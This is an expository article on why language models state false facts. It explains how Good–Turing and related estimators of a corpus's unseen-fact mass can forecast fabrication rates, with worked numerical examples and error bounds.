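# Estimating the unseen-fact mass of a corpus to predict language model fabrication

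## Fabricated facts and what a corpus leaves out

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and one of their best-known faults is producing statements that sound right but are false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

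Those answers look plausible because each is a real day of the year in the format the question asked for. Newer systems fail in the same way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, report that in November 2025 GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek gave three different expansions of the acronym PGGB, all wrong. One was an investment fund, and the answer named the stock exchange it supposedly trades on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, still lists false statements among the things AI systems cannot avoid with very high reliability.

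Some of these errors may be predictable before anyone asks the model a question. A model learns from a finite body of text, which omits most people's birthdays and part of every other domain. Statisticians can estimate the size of the missing part from the facts that appear exactly once, using the Good–Turing estimate, developed by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. Theorems from 2024 and 2025 relate that estimate to the rate at which a model states falsehoods.

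### Where a model's facts come from

A model's corpus is the text that developers train it on, and most of that text comes from the web. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) lists the usual sources: pages from Common Crawl (a nonprofit that regularly archives billions of web pages), computer code, digitised books, academic papers and Wikipedia. Common Crawl supplies 85.3% of the three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in Dolma, a corpus published in full.

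That is far more than anyone could read, but it is still only a sample. Collection stops at a knowledge cutoff, which for GPT-5, released in August 2025, was 30 September 2024. Developers also filter out harmful pages and delete duplicates. Many facts never reach the public web, such as what an ordinary person ate last Tuesday. Most companies keep the detailed contents of their corpora private, so outsiders can count facts only in the few open ones, such as Dolma.

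Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer adjusts the model to predict the next token of the corpus as well as possible, which produces a base model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses that sentences in the corpus aren't labeled true or false. The model therefore has only examples of fluent text to learn from. Given the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", a base model will supply a date, because that is how such sentences continue.

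Post-training then shapes the base model's behaviour. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs they want and penalises outputs they don't. One aim is to reduce false statements, partly by getting the model to abstain (answer "I don't know"). *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, an open family of models, used 5.93 trillion tokens in the first stage of pretraining and 45 billion in post-training, which is under 1% as much. Judging by volume, nearly all the facts a model can reproduce come from pretraining, so the theory concerns gaps in the pretraining corpus.

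### What counts as a fabrication

A fabrication is a plausible but false statement that a language model produces. The usual term in the literature is "hallucination". Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace that term to machine translation, where researchers used it for output unrelated to the input sentence. Researchers on summarisation then used it for anything in a summary that the original document did not support, even if it was true. The term came to mean "false about the world" later, as models began answering questions without a source document.

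The older sense, which is still in use, describes a different problem. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a news article reports that a company's quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion fell short of the $2.3 billion that analysts expected, but the model's summary states that the company beat expectations. The correct information was in the input, so how often the corpus mentions the company makes no difference. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, see no clear statistical reason why errors like this must happen, since one can check each summary against its article and discard those that contradict it.

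Reasoning errors are a separate problem from missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, though the correct answer is 1. This is probably because the model processes the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which works through intermediate steps before answering, spells the word out and counts correctly. Kalai and colleagues class letter-counting errors as hallucinations in their 2025 paper, while Kalai and Vempala note that people often class mistakes on rule-governed questions as reasoning or arithmetic errors. A useful test is to ask what would fix the mistake, since a better counting method would correct the number of Ds but a model can't reliably correct a wrong birthday without the date.

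Researchers also disagree about whether an outdated answer is a hallucination. Suppose a model's corpus ends in September 2023, and in late 2024 a user asks where the latest Summer Olympics took place. The model answers Tokyo, but the correct answer is Paris. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens* that this should not count as a hallucination, because Tokyo agrees with everything in the corpus. It does count under OpenAI's definition, "plausible but false statements". The dispute doesn't affect the theorems, which assume an unchanging world and a corpus without errors, so a false statement cannot agree with the corpus. It matters when measuring real models, because including outdated answers raises the fabrication rate (the probability that a generated statement or answer is a fabrication), and a count of rare facts would not predict those answers.

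### Arbitrary and systematic facts

An arbitrary fact is one that no rule lets us infer from other facts. A stranger's birthday is arbitrary. Kalai and Vempala give the invented example that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. Systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523 and 3 + 8 = 11, do follow from rules. A model can get both of these right even if neither appears in its corpus, because the corpus contains plenty of other comparisons and sums from which it can learn the rules.

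A person's birthday can't be inferred from other people's birthdays. In the formal setup that Kalai and colleagues use, each question has a set of possible answers, and the correct one is chosen at random, with every answer equally likely and each question independent of the others. A model trained on a billion birthdays therefore still has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing a new person's correctly.

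In an example from OpenAI, an algorithm learns to tell cats from dogs using millions of labelled photographs. If the labels were the pets' birthdays instead, no algorithm, however advanced, could reliably predict a new pet's birthday. So a model can get an arbitrary fact right only by luck, unless the fact was in the corpus or is included with the question.

The line between the two kinds of fact is a bit unclear. Someone who eats the same lunch in the same place every day is predictable, so Kalai and Vempala leave such people out of their model. An arbitrary fact is also not necessarily obscure. No rule yields the capital of a country, yet models rarely get capitals wrong because the corpus repeats them so often. The same is true of Einstein's birthday, while another person's may appear in only one obituary.

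Invented references have been one of the most prominent complaints about chatbots, although one would expect models to do well on citations. A paper's title and year are about as arbitrary as a birthday, but authors want readers, and a typical paper appears on a personal web page, on a CV, on a publication server and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, suggest that the cause could be the model rather than the corpus, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text would. If they are right, gaps in the corpus account for only some fabrications, and a forecast based on those gaps will tend to be too low.

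### The corpus as a sample of facts

Estimating how much a corpus leaves out requires a model of what it could have contained. Kalai and Vempala imagine a source that emits documents, each stating at most one fact. For every fact y, there is a probability p(y) that the next document states it. The corpus consists of n independent draws from this source, and the probabilities stay the same throughout.

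Let U be the set of facts that the corpus does not contain. The unseen-fact mass, p(U), is the sum of p(y) over all facts y in U. This is the probability that the next fact from the source is not in the corpus. Statisticians call it the missing mass.

A toy example shows why nobody can read this number directly off the corpus. A local newspaper prints birthday notices, each about one person, and a corpus contains ten of them. Ana appears four times, Ben three times, and Cara, Dev and Eli once each. Here are two towns that could both have produced these notices.

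| Person | Notices in the corpus | Chance per notice, small town | Chance per notice, large town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ben | 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Cara, Dev, Eli | 1 each | 0.10 each | 0.01 each |
| 27 other people | 0 | no such people | 0.01 each |
| **Unseen-fact mass p(U)** | | **0** | **0.27** |

In the small town, the corpus is complete, so the next notice is certain to repeat a birthday already in it. In the large town, the next notice has a 27% chance of being about somebody new. The ten notices are the same in both towns, so the difference comes from the probabilities of people who never appeared, and the corpus has no record of them.

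The mass also differs from the share of facts that are missing. The large town's corpus lacks 27 of 32 birthdays, or 84%, but the mass is much lower because Ana and Ben get most of the notices. The mass is the more natural quantity for predicting errors, at least if people ask about facts roughly as often as the source mentions them.

Still, the corpus offers some evidence about how many people it leaves out. Besides the seven notices about Ana and Ben, it contains three notices, each about a different person. That would happen 22% of the time if only three other people existed, as in the small town, and 90% of the time if thirty did. We would therefore expect to see several people mentioned only once when many others are not mentioned at all, and the Good–Turing estimate quantifies this intuition.

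Kalai and Vempala assume that training data consists of independent draws from an error-free source. In real corpora, websites copy one another, the world changes, and developers delete duplicates. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge this but treat their assumption as the best case, reasoning that if models fabricate even then, messier data is unlikely to prevent it. That is a fair argument for showing that fabrication happens. It is less useful for forecasting fabrication accurately, because copying and deleting change the counts used in the forecast.

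### Calibration

The last idea, calibration, comes from weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and the forecaster's other percentages hold up equally well. The statistician A. P. Dawid introduced this example in 1982. A language model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns agree with the frequencies with which things occur in its source, and miscalibration measures how far they disagree.

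Kalai and Vempala point out that a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but useless. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for a stranger's birthday is also calibrated but uninformative, although no one could make a better prediction. A forecaster can report a 30% chance of rain, but a model that generates a sentence stating the birthday has to include a particular date, and that date will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

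Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because better-matched probabilities predict the corpus better. Post-training can undo some of that calibration. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, the base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was correct, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. This is why the theorems are about calibrated base models, and why applying them to the chatbots people use requires further argument.

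Suppose we sort the facts in a corpus by domain, such as birthdays, country capitals and citations. Can counts from that corpus predict which domains a model will fabricate in, and how often?

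## The Good–Turing estimate of unseen mass

The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen-fact mass is the singleton rate. To get it, we count the facts that appear exactly once in the corpus and divide by the total number of fact mentions.

Alan Turing worked out the method during the Second World War at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where I. J. Good was his assistant. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, describe it as part of Turing's work on the German Enigma cipher. A codebreaker who has seen certain cipher keys wants to know how likely the next key is to be new. Naturalists have the same problem with species, and Good published the method in a 1953 paper on species frequencies, crediting Turing.

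The method was later used in early language models, which predicted the next word from counts of short word sequences. Without a correction, those models would have given zero probability to any sequence missing from their corpus. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) describes Good–Turing estimation as one of the standard corrections.

### Why singletons estimate what is missing

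Suppose we take one mention out of the corpus and treat it as the next to arrive. It is new only if its fact appears nowhere else in the corpus, which makes that fact a singleton. If we do this for every mention in turn, the share that are new equals the singleton rate.

The algebra is short. Take a fact with probability p and a corpus of n independent draws. The fact appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n draws could be the one that states it and the other n − 1 must all state something else. Adding this up over all facts gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by n gives

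expected singleton rate = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

The same fact is absent from the whole corpus with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and when it is absent it adds p to the unseen mass. So

expected unseen mass = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ.

The two expectations differ only in their exponents, so the expected singleton rate after n draws equals the expected unseen mass after n − 1 draws. Since the unseen mass never rises as the corpus grows, the estimate is slightly too high on average. The excess is Σ p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which Berend and Kontorovich express as 1/n times the expected total probability of the singletons. That total can't exceed 1, so the bias lies between 0 and 1/n. With 10,000 mentions, it is at most 0.01 percentage points, whatever the probabilities of the individual facts.

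For both towns from the previous section, the Good–Turing estimate is nearly right on average, but with only ten notices it can be far off in a particular case. The towns' shared corpus of ten birthday notices has three singletons, so the estimate is 30% for both, while the true unseen mass is 27% in the large town and 0% in the small one. Averaged over all the sets of ten notices each town could have produced, the singleton rate is 13% and the unseen mass is 12% in the small town, and they are 29% and 28% in the large town.

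### Mentions and distinct facts

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 mentions of birth dates, covering 3,000 people. Of these, 1,500 appear once, 500 twice, 250 three times, and the other 750 more often. The singleton rate is 1,500 / 10,000 = 15%, so we estimate a 15% chance that the next mention will be about someone not yet mentioned.

The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of singletons by the total number of mentions, because the unseen mass is a probability per mention. Someone who appears 40 times in the corpus therefore adds 40 to the denominator, but would add only one if it counted distinct people. Dividing by distinct people gives 1,500 / 3,000 = 50%, which is the share of people in this corpus who are singletons. Using that figure as the estimate would more than triple the forecast.

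The two figures are easy to confuse. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues consider a corpus in which "20% of birthday facts appear exactly once". This could mean 20% of the people or 20% of the mentions, and only the second is a singleton rate. If 20% of the 3,000 people in our example were singletons, that would be 600 people and a singleton rate of 6%. Kalai and Vempala's abstract also refers to "the fraction of facts that occur exactly once", although the formula in their introduction divides by n. To convert a share of distinct facts into a singleton rate, we divide it by the average number of mentions per fact, which is 3.3 in the example.

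### Facts that appear once, twice or more

Turing and Good's method also covers the facts that are in the corpus. Let N₁ be the number of facts that appear once, N₂ the number that appear twice, and so on. The rule is that all the facts that appear r times have a combined probability of about

(r + 1)Nᵣ₊₁ / n.

With r = 0 this is the singleton rate. The same reasoning applies to other values of r. If we take out one mention of a fact that appears r + 1 times, the rest of the corpus contains that fact r times. There are (r + 1)Nᵣ₊₁ such mentions, and their share of all mentions estimates how often the next mention would concern a fact already seen r times.

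The obvious alternative is to assume that facts have the same share of future mentions as they have of the corpus, which gives rNᵣ / n. Ohannessian and Dahleh (2012), in *Rare Probability Estimation under Regularly Varying Heavy Tails*, compare the two. Good showed that the bias of his rule never exceeds 1/n for any source, and the obvious alternative has no such guarantee. In the running example they give these results:

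| Appearances in the corpus | People | Share of the corpus | Good–Turing estimate of future share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | unknown | 0% | 15% |
| One | 1,500 | 15% | 10% |
| Two | 500 | 10% | 7.5% |
| Three or more | 1,000 | 75% | 67.5% |

Setting aside 15% of the probability for new people lowers the probability for people already in the corpus, and the table shows by how much for each group. A person who appears once accounts for 1 in 10,000 mentions in the corpus but has only about a 1 in 15,000 chance of being the subject of the next mention, which is a third lower. The estimate is lower because many of these people are rarer than one appearance suggests and were included by luck, while equally rare people were left out.

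The rule works poorly for facts that appear very often. If one celebrity appears 412 times and nobody appears 413 times, the rule gives the celebrity a probability of zero. Statisticians therefore smooth the counts or use the plain share of mentions, which is accurate for common facts. This problem does not affect the estimate of the unseen mass as long as there are plenty of singletons.

### How far off the estimate can be

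A forecaster has only one corpus, so a small average bias isn't enough. In 2000, McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, gave a range around the estimate that contains the true unseen mass with high probability. Kalai and Vempala combine later versions of this work into a convenient formula. Let M be the unseen mass, GT the singleton rate, and γ the chance of failure that we are willing to accept. Then, with probability at least 1 − γ,

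|M − GT| ≤ 1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / n).

The 1/n covers the bias. The rest covers luck, which can affect both the singleton rate and the unseen mass.

The singleton rate stays close to its average because replacing one mention with another changes the number of singletons by at most two. McDiarmid's inequality then gives a margin of √2 × √(ln(4/γ) / n).

The unseen mass is harder to control because one draw can change it a great deal. The first mention of a common fact removes that fact's whole probability from the unseen mass. In *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*, McAllester and Ortiz (2003) dealt with this by using the limited number of draws. If some facts are absent, others have more room to appear, so the errors tend to offset one another, and the total varies no more than it would if each fact were present or absent independently. This gives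 a margin of √(ln(4/γ) / n). In *On the Concentration of the Missing Mass*, Berend and Kontorovich (2012) gave a simpler proof and a tighter limit on how far the mass can fall below its average.

Adding the margins gives 1 + √2, or about 2.41, which Kalai and Vempala round up to 2.42. The logarithm contains a 4 because each of the two quantities can be too high or too low, and each of these four failures gets a quarter of γ.

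For 95% confidence we set γ = 0.05. With 10,000 mentions the margin is 5.1 percentage points, so the unseen mass in the running example is between about 10% and 20%. With a million mentions the margin is half a percentage point. A claim that a model must fabricate at least a certain amount needs only a lower limit on the unseen mass. A one-sided version of the formula gives a slightly tighter lower limit, which is 10.9% in the running example.

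These margins hold for every possible source, so they are wide. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, gives a formula for the typical error instead. The average squared error is approximately

[2N₂/n + (N₁/n)(1 − N₁/n)] / n,

where N₁ and N₂ are the expected counts. If we put in the counts from the running example, the typical error is about 0.5 points, a tenth of the guaranteed margin.

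The error isn't much larger even for the worst possible source. Skorski proves that the average squared error is at most about 0.608/n, which gives a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points with 10,000 mentions. The error is largest when all the facts are equally likely and there are slightly more facts than mentions. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that no estimator can guarantee an average squared error below 0.25/n, which corresponds to 0.5 percentage points. A better estimator could therefore reduce the worst-case typical error by little more than a third. All of these figures assume that mentions are drawn independently, which isn't true when text is copied.

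### When the unseen mass is small

An error of half a percentage point is minor if the unseen mass is 15%, but it is 25 times an unseen mass of 0.02%. Suppose another corpus has 10,000 mentions of countries' capitals and only two singletons. The estimate is 0.02%, and the guaranteed range runs from 0 to 5.1%. One more singleton would raise the estimate by half. Predicting whether a model will get 1 answer in 5,000 wrong or 1 in 500 requires an estimation error that is small relative to the unseen mass.

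An estimator is relatively consistent if the ratio of its estimate to the true value approaches 1 as the corpus grows. This is much stricter than requiring the absolute error to shrink towards zero. For any fixed source, the unseen mass itself shrinks towards zero as the corpus grows, so an estimator that always returns zero would meet the weaker requirement. Berend and Kontorovich prove that this decline can be arbitrarily slow, so even a corpus of trillions of words could be missing a large part of some domain.

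Good–Turing fails the relative test for some sources. One example is a geometric distribution in which the most common fact takes half of all mentions, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. A corpus drawn from this source has about 1.4 singletons on average, whether it contains 10,000 mentions or a million. About one corpus in five has no singletons, which makes the estimate zero even though the true unseen mass is always positive. Ohannessian and Dahleh use geometric distributions to prove that Good–Turing is not relatively consistent for every source.

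Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no estimator can guarantee a small relative error for every source. They start from the halving source and, beyond a certain point, split each share between a pair of facts, giving one a quarter of the share and the other three quarters. Consider two such sources that differ only in which fact of a certain pair gets the larger part. Suppose a corpus contains the first fact of that pair, every more common fact, and no others. The unseen mass is then 7/5 times as large if the missing fact of the pair has the larger part as it is if that fact has the smaller part.

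As with the two towns, the corpus is identical in both cases, so any estimator gives the same answer for both and must be wrong for at least one. Mossel and Ohannessian show that this keeps happening as the corpus grows, and they choose the order of each pair so that a given estimator never converges. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) reaches the same conclusion with a simpler proof.

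This result rules out a universal guarantee, but it gives little indication of how often estimates go wrong in practice. Mossel and Ohannessian establish a probability of only 2 in 10,000 for the ambiguous corpus, though they did not seriously try to find the best figure. Their result also concerns estimators that must work for a very broad range of sources. If we knew that a source was exactly geometric, for instance, we could estimate its one unknown parameter and calculate the unseen mass from that.

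### Why heavy tails help

The halving source is difficult because the probabilities of its rare facts shrink so quickly that there are never many singletons to count. A source has a heavy tail if a large number of rare facts together hold a substantial share of the probability. The standard example is a power law, in which the probability of the jth most common fact is proportional to (1/j)^(1/α), with α between 0 and 1. A larger α means a heavier tail.

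When α = 1/2, the probabilities are proportional to 1/j². A corpus of 10,000 mentions then has about 69 singletons on average, and a corpus of a million has about 690. Random variation matters less as the number of singletons rises, and by Skorski's formula the typical error falls from about 15% of the unseen mass in the smaller corpus to about 5% in the larger one.

Ohannessian and Dahleh prove that Good–Turing is relatively consistent for all sources with tails of roughly this kind. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2017) extends the result to a wider class that includes some sources with lighter tails than a power law. The key condition is that the expected number of singletons grows without limit as the corpus grows. The halving source fails this condition because its expected number stays at 1.4.

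Ayed and colleagues also show that, for a power law, the relative error shrinks in proportion to n to the power −α/2, and they prove that no estimator can achieve a faster rate across all power laws with the same α. Good–Turing achieves this rate even when α is unknown. With α = 1/2, collecting a hundred times as many mentions reduces the relative error by a factor of about 3.

Facts in real text probably meet the condition in many domains. Mossel and Ohannessian note that language is often heavy-tailed, and Kalai and Vempala point out that in power-law data a constant fraction of the distinct items appear exactly once, even as the dataset grows. Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that this fraction is an estimate of α, so the 50% figure from the running example suggests an α of about 0.5. The fit is rough, because with that α we would expect about 375 people to appear twice, and the example has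 500.

The expected unseen mass for capitals is limited because there are only about 200 of them. Berend and Kontorovich prove that for a domain of m facts and a sample of n mentions, it is at most m/(en), where e is about 2.718. For 200 capitals and 10,000 mentions this bound is 0.7%, however unevenly the mentions are spread. We can therefore be fairly confident that gaps in the corpus will cause few errors about capitals, even though we can't tell from two singletons whether the unseen mass is 0.02% or several times that. For birth dates, with 1,500 singletons, the estimate is typically off by only about 3% of its value.

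## Estimators that extend or improve on Good–Turing

The singleton rate estimates how likely the next mention is to concern a missing fact. A developer deciding whether to collect more text needs to know instead how many new facts the extra text would bring. Someone writing a test with one question per person needs to know how many people are missing, however rarely the source mentions them. Statisticians estimate both numbers from the same counts that Good–Turing uses.

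### How much a larger corpus would reveal

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Good and his colleague G. H. Toulmin improved on Fisher's answer in 1956. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) gives Good and Toulmin's calculation as 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … + 6 = 75 new species.

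To see where the alternating signs come from, let t be the size of the new batch relative to the corpus, so that t = 1 means doubling it. Suppose a fact appears λ times on average in a corpus of the present size, and its count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events. The fact is absent from the corpus with probability e^(−λ) and turns up in the new batch with probability 1 − e^(−tλ). The expected number of new facts is therefore

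Σ e^(−λ) (1 − e^(−tλ)).

The bracket expands to tλ − (tλ)²/2! + (tλ)³/3! − …, and the expected number of facts that appear exactly i times is Σ e^(−λ) λⁱ/i!. Each power of λ thus matches one of the counts, which gives

new facts ≈ tN₁ − t²N₂ + t³N₃ − t⁴N₄ + …

The first term is the singleton rate times the number of new mentions. It counts mentions of missing facts, so a fact that the new batch mentions three times counts three times. The second term subtracts the expected number of pairs of mentions of the same missing fact, and the third adds back the expected number of triples. Three mentions contain three pairs and one triple, so the fact is counted once (3 − 3 + 1 = 1).

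In the running example, 1,500 people appear once, 500 twice and 250 three times. To complete the sum, suppose that 150 appear four times and 100 five times, and that of the other 500, 230 appear an odd number of times and 270 an even number. Doubling the corpus would then add

1,500 − 500 + 250 − 150 + 100 + 230 − 270 = 1,160 people.

If the share of mentions that introduce a new person stayed at 15%, the second 10,000 mentions would add 1,500 people. The series predicts fewer because the rate falls as unseen people appear. Orlitsky and colleagues' variance formula puts the forecast's typical error at no more than about 65 people. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) proves that for t up to 1, no estimator can reduce the worst-case average squared error by more than half, and shows how to put a prediction interval around the forecast.

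Independence is a doubtful assumption for web pages, since a page about a football team may list eleven birthdays at once. Eriksson also analyses this case and finds that the series stays accurate at the same rate even if facts on the same page are dependent, as long as the pages are independent draws and the number of facts per page is limited.

### Looking further ahead

When the corpus more than doubles, the series still gives an estimate that is right on average, but its variance makes it useless. With t = 2, the term for people who appear i times has a weight of magnitude 2ⁱ. A single person who appears 40 times contributes −2⁴⁰, which throws the forecast off by about a trillion people.

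Cutting the series off after a fixed number of terms can still leave a large error, because for some sources most facts appear about as often as the cutoff and the last term dominates. Orlitsky and colleagues found that moving the cutoff by one term usually flips the sign of the error. They therefore choose the cutoff L at random and average over the choices, which multiplies the ith term by the probability that L is at least i. Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted had introduced one estimator of this form in 1976 to study Shakespeare's vocabulary, and researchers used it for decades without a proof that it worked.

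In the best version that Orlitsky and colleagues analyse, L is the number of heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 2/(t + 2), where k is ½ log₃(nt²/(t − 1)), rounded up. For tripling a corpus of 10,000 mentions (n = 10,000, t = 2), that means five tosses of a fair coin.

| Appearances in the corpus | People | Weight in the plain series, t = 2 | Weight after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
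| One | 1,500 | +2 | +1.94 |
| Two | 500 | −4 | −3.25 |
| Three | 250 | +8 | +4 |
| Four | 150 | −16 | −3 |
| Five | 100 | +32 | +1 |
| More than five | 500 | ±64 or larger | 0 |

The smoothed weights predict about 1,930 new people from 20,000 further mentions. Smoothing introduces some bias, and Orlitsky and colleagues' bounds limit the typical error to about 200 people, three times the figure for doubling. In tests on real data, Orlitsky and colleagues accurately predicted the number of distinct words in *Hamlet* (4,804 among 31,999) from a fifth of the text, and had similar results with a million surnames sampled from the United States census.

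They also prove that t can grow only in proportion to log n, and that no estimator can do better for every source. If we accept a typical error of a tenth of the number of new mentions, their formula for large corpora guarantees a t of about 0.4 ln n. That is 3.6 for 10,000 mentions and 5.5 for a million, so a hundred times as much text increases t by only about half. This is because an estimator that worked for a much larger t would in effect count all the facts there are, including those too rare to appear in the corpus.

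Later work has refined the method within that range. When the sample triples, the smoothed estimator's squared error, relative to the square of the number of new mentions, shrinks roughly as n^(−0.63). Eriksson reports that the best possible rate is about n^(−0.67), ignoring logarithmic factors. Eriksson's estimator has much better guarantees at realistic sample sizes.

Going beyond it requires an assumption about the rare facts. If the source has a power-law tail, the number of distinct facts grows as n^α, and a corpus with S distinct facts will gain

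S((1 + t)^α − 1)

new ones. For α, Eriksson recommends N₁/S, which is 0.5 in the running example. The formula then predicts 1,240 new people from doubling the corpus, close to the 1,160 from the series. For a corpus a hundred times as large it predicts 27,000. That corpus would have 30,000 people in a million mentions, half of them singletons, so the unseen mass would fall from 15% to 1.5%. A developer would need a hundred times as much text to cut the forecast fabrication rate by a factor of ten, and even this holds only if the power law continues well past the part of the tail that the corpus shows.

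### How many facts are missing

The statistician Anne Chao proposed the best-known estimator of the number of unseen facts in 1984. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, use it in the form

N₀ ≈ ((n − 1)/n) × N₁² / (2N₂).

The running example gives a lower bound of 1,500² / 1,000, or 2,250, on the expected number of missing people. This bound follows from the Good–Turing estimates. The missing people together hold about 15% of the probability, and a person who appears once has, on average, about a 1 in 15,000 chance of being the subject of the next mention. If the average missing person had the same chance, there would be 0.15 × 15,000 = 2,250 of them. But rarer people are more likely to be missing, so the average missing person is at least as rare as the average person who appears once, and it takes at least 2,250 missing people to make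 up the 15%.

If each fact is weighted by e^(−λ), its chance of being absent, the weighted average of λ is N₁/N₀ and that of λ² is 2N₂/N₀, where the counts stand for their expected values. An average square is never smaller than the square of the average, so 2N₂/N₀ ≥ (N₁/N₀)², which rearranges to N₀ ≥ N₁²/(2N₂). The two sides are equal only when every fact is equally common. In a particular corpus the estimate can still be too high by chance, and the formula is undefined when no fact appears exactly twice, as in the corpus of ten birthday notices.

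No matching upper bound exists. Orlitsky and colleagues point out that there could be infinitely many facts too improbable to appear in any corpus of realistic size. Under the power law above, a corpus a hundred times as large would include 27,000 more people, twelve times Chao's figure. We can set an upper bound if we know that every fact has a probability of at least 1/k. A corpus on the order of k/log k mentions is then enough to estimate the total.

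The number of missing people matters for a test that picks each person in the domain with equal probability. In the running example, at least 2,250 of the 5,250 people, or 43%, are missing. A model could therefore do much worse on such a test than the 15% singleton rate suggests, without contradicting the theory.

### Estimating the unseen mass more accurately

A better estimator of the unseen mass would directly improve a forecast based on it, but in the worst case Good–Turing leaves little room for improvement. *Improved Bounds for Minimax Risk of Estimating Missing Mass* (Acharya, Bao and colleagues, 2018) proves that in large samples no estimator can get the worst-case squared error below 0.570/n, compared with 0.608/n for Good–Turing. A better estimator could therefore reduce the worst-case squared error by at most about 6%, or the typical error by 3%, far less than the third that earlier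 results left open.

If we knew that all facts were equally common, which is Good–Turing's worst case, we could ignore the singletons and use only m, the number of distinct facts observed. We would find the total number of facts, k, that makes m most likely and estimate the unseen mass as 1 − m/k. This method achieves 0.570/n on uniform sources.

Real domains are rarely uniform, and we may know something about them in advance. *Generalized Good-Turing Improves Missing Mass Estimation* (Painsky, 2023) defines a wider family of estimators, derives an upper bound on their squared error, and chooses the parameters that minimise that bound. Without assuming a limit on the number of facts, this gives a simple formula with a lower error bound than Good–Turing's, though Acharya and colleagues showed that the improvement in the worst case can't exceed 6%. Painsky reports that the bound improves significantly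 when the number of facts has a known upper limit, as it does for countries' capitals.

Lee and Böhme start from the bias instead. They prove that the expected unseen mass equals

N₁/n − N₂/C(n, 2) + N₃/C(n, 3) − … ± Σ pⁿ⁺¹,

where the counts again stand for their expected values and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k mentions out of n. Good–Turing is the first term. The last term is the only one that depends on anything besides the counts, and it shrinks exponentially as the corpus grows. In the running example, however, the second term changes the estimate by only 0.001 percentage points, while the typical error from chance is about half a point. Lee and Böhme's tests agree with this, as using the whole series leaves the squared error about where it was.

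The result lets one rewrite the expected unseen mass in a huge number of ways, each of which suggests an estimator with a different variance. Lee and Böhme search among these estimators with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to the best candidates and keeps those with the lowest estimated error. They tested it on six types of source, each with 200 possible facts. With samples of 100, 200 and 400 draws, the average squared error was 74%, 77% and 84% of Good–Turing's. The least favourable case was a strongly skewed source with 100 draws, where the error was 103% of Good–Turing's. When there were at least as many draws as facts, the search beat Good–Turing in over 96% of runs (over 93% in the paper's 2025 conference version).

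A 20% cut in squared error reduces the typical error by about 11%, which is worthwhile, but the method has drawbacks. Each search took about seven minutes on these tiny samples, and an estimator found for one source can do badly on another, so every domain would need its own search. More importantly, Lee and Böhme calculate squared error as the estimator's variance plus its squared bias, which measures error relative to the average unseen mass over all the samples a source could produce. A forecaster needs the mass missing from one particular corpus, which varies around that average, so the gain in forecasting is probably smaller.

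Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025), in *Besting Good—Turing*, estimate the probability of every fact at once. Their method, nonparametric maximum likelihood, treats the expected counts λ of all the facts as draws from some unknown distribution and finds the distribution that makes the observed counts most likely. From it they calculate fᵣ, the number of facts that ought to appear r times, and give each fact that did appear r times a probability proportional to

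(r + 1) fᵣ₊₁ / fᵣ.

This estimator applies the Good–Turing rule to fitted counts instead of raw ones. The fitted counts have no gaps, so very common facts no longer get a probability of zero. It also removes the need to choose a smoothing method by hand.

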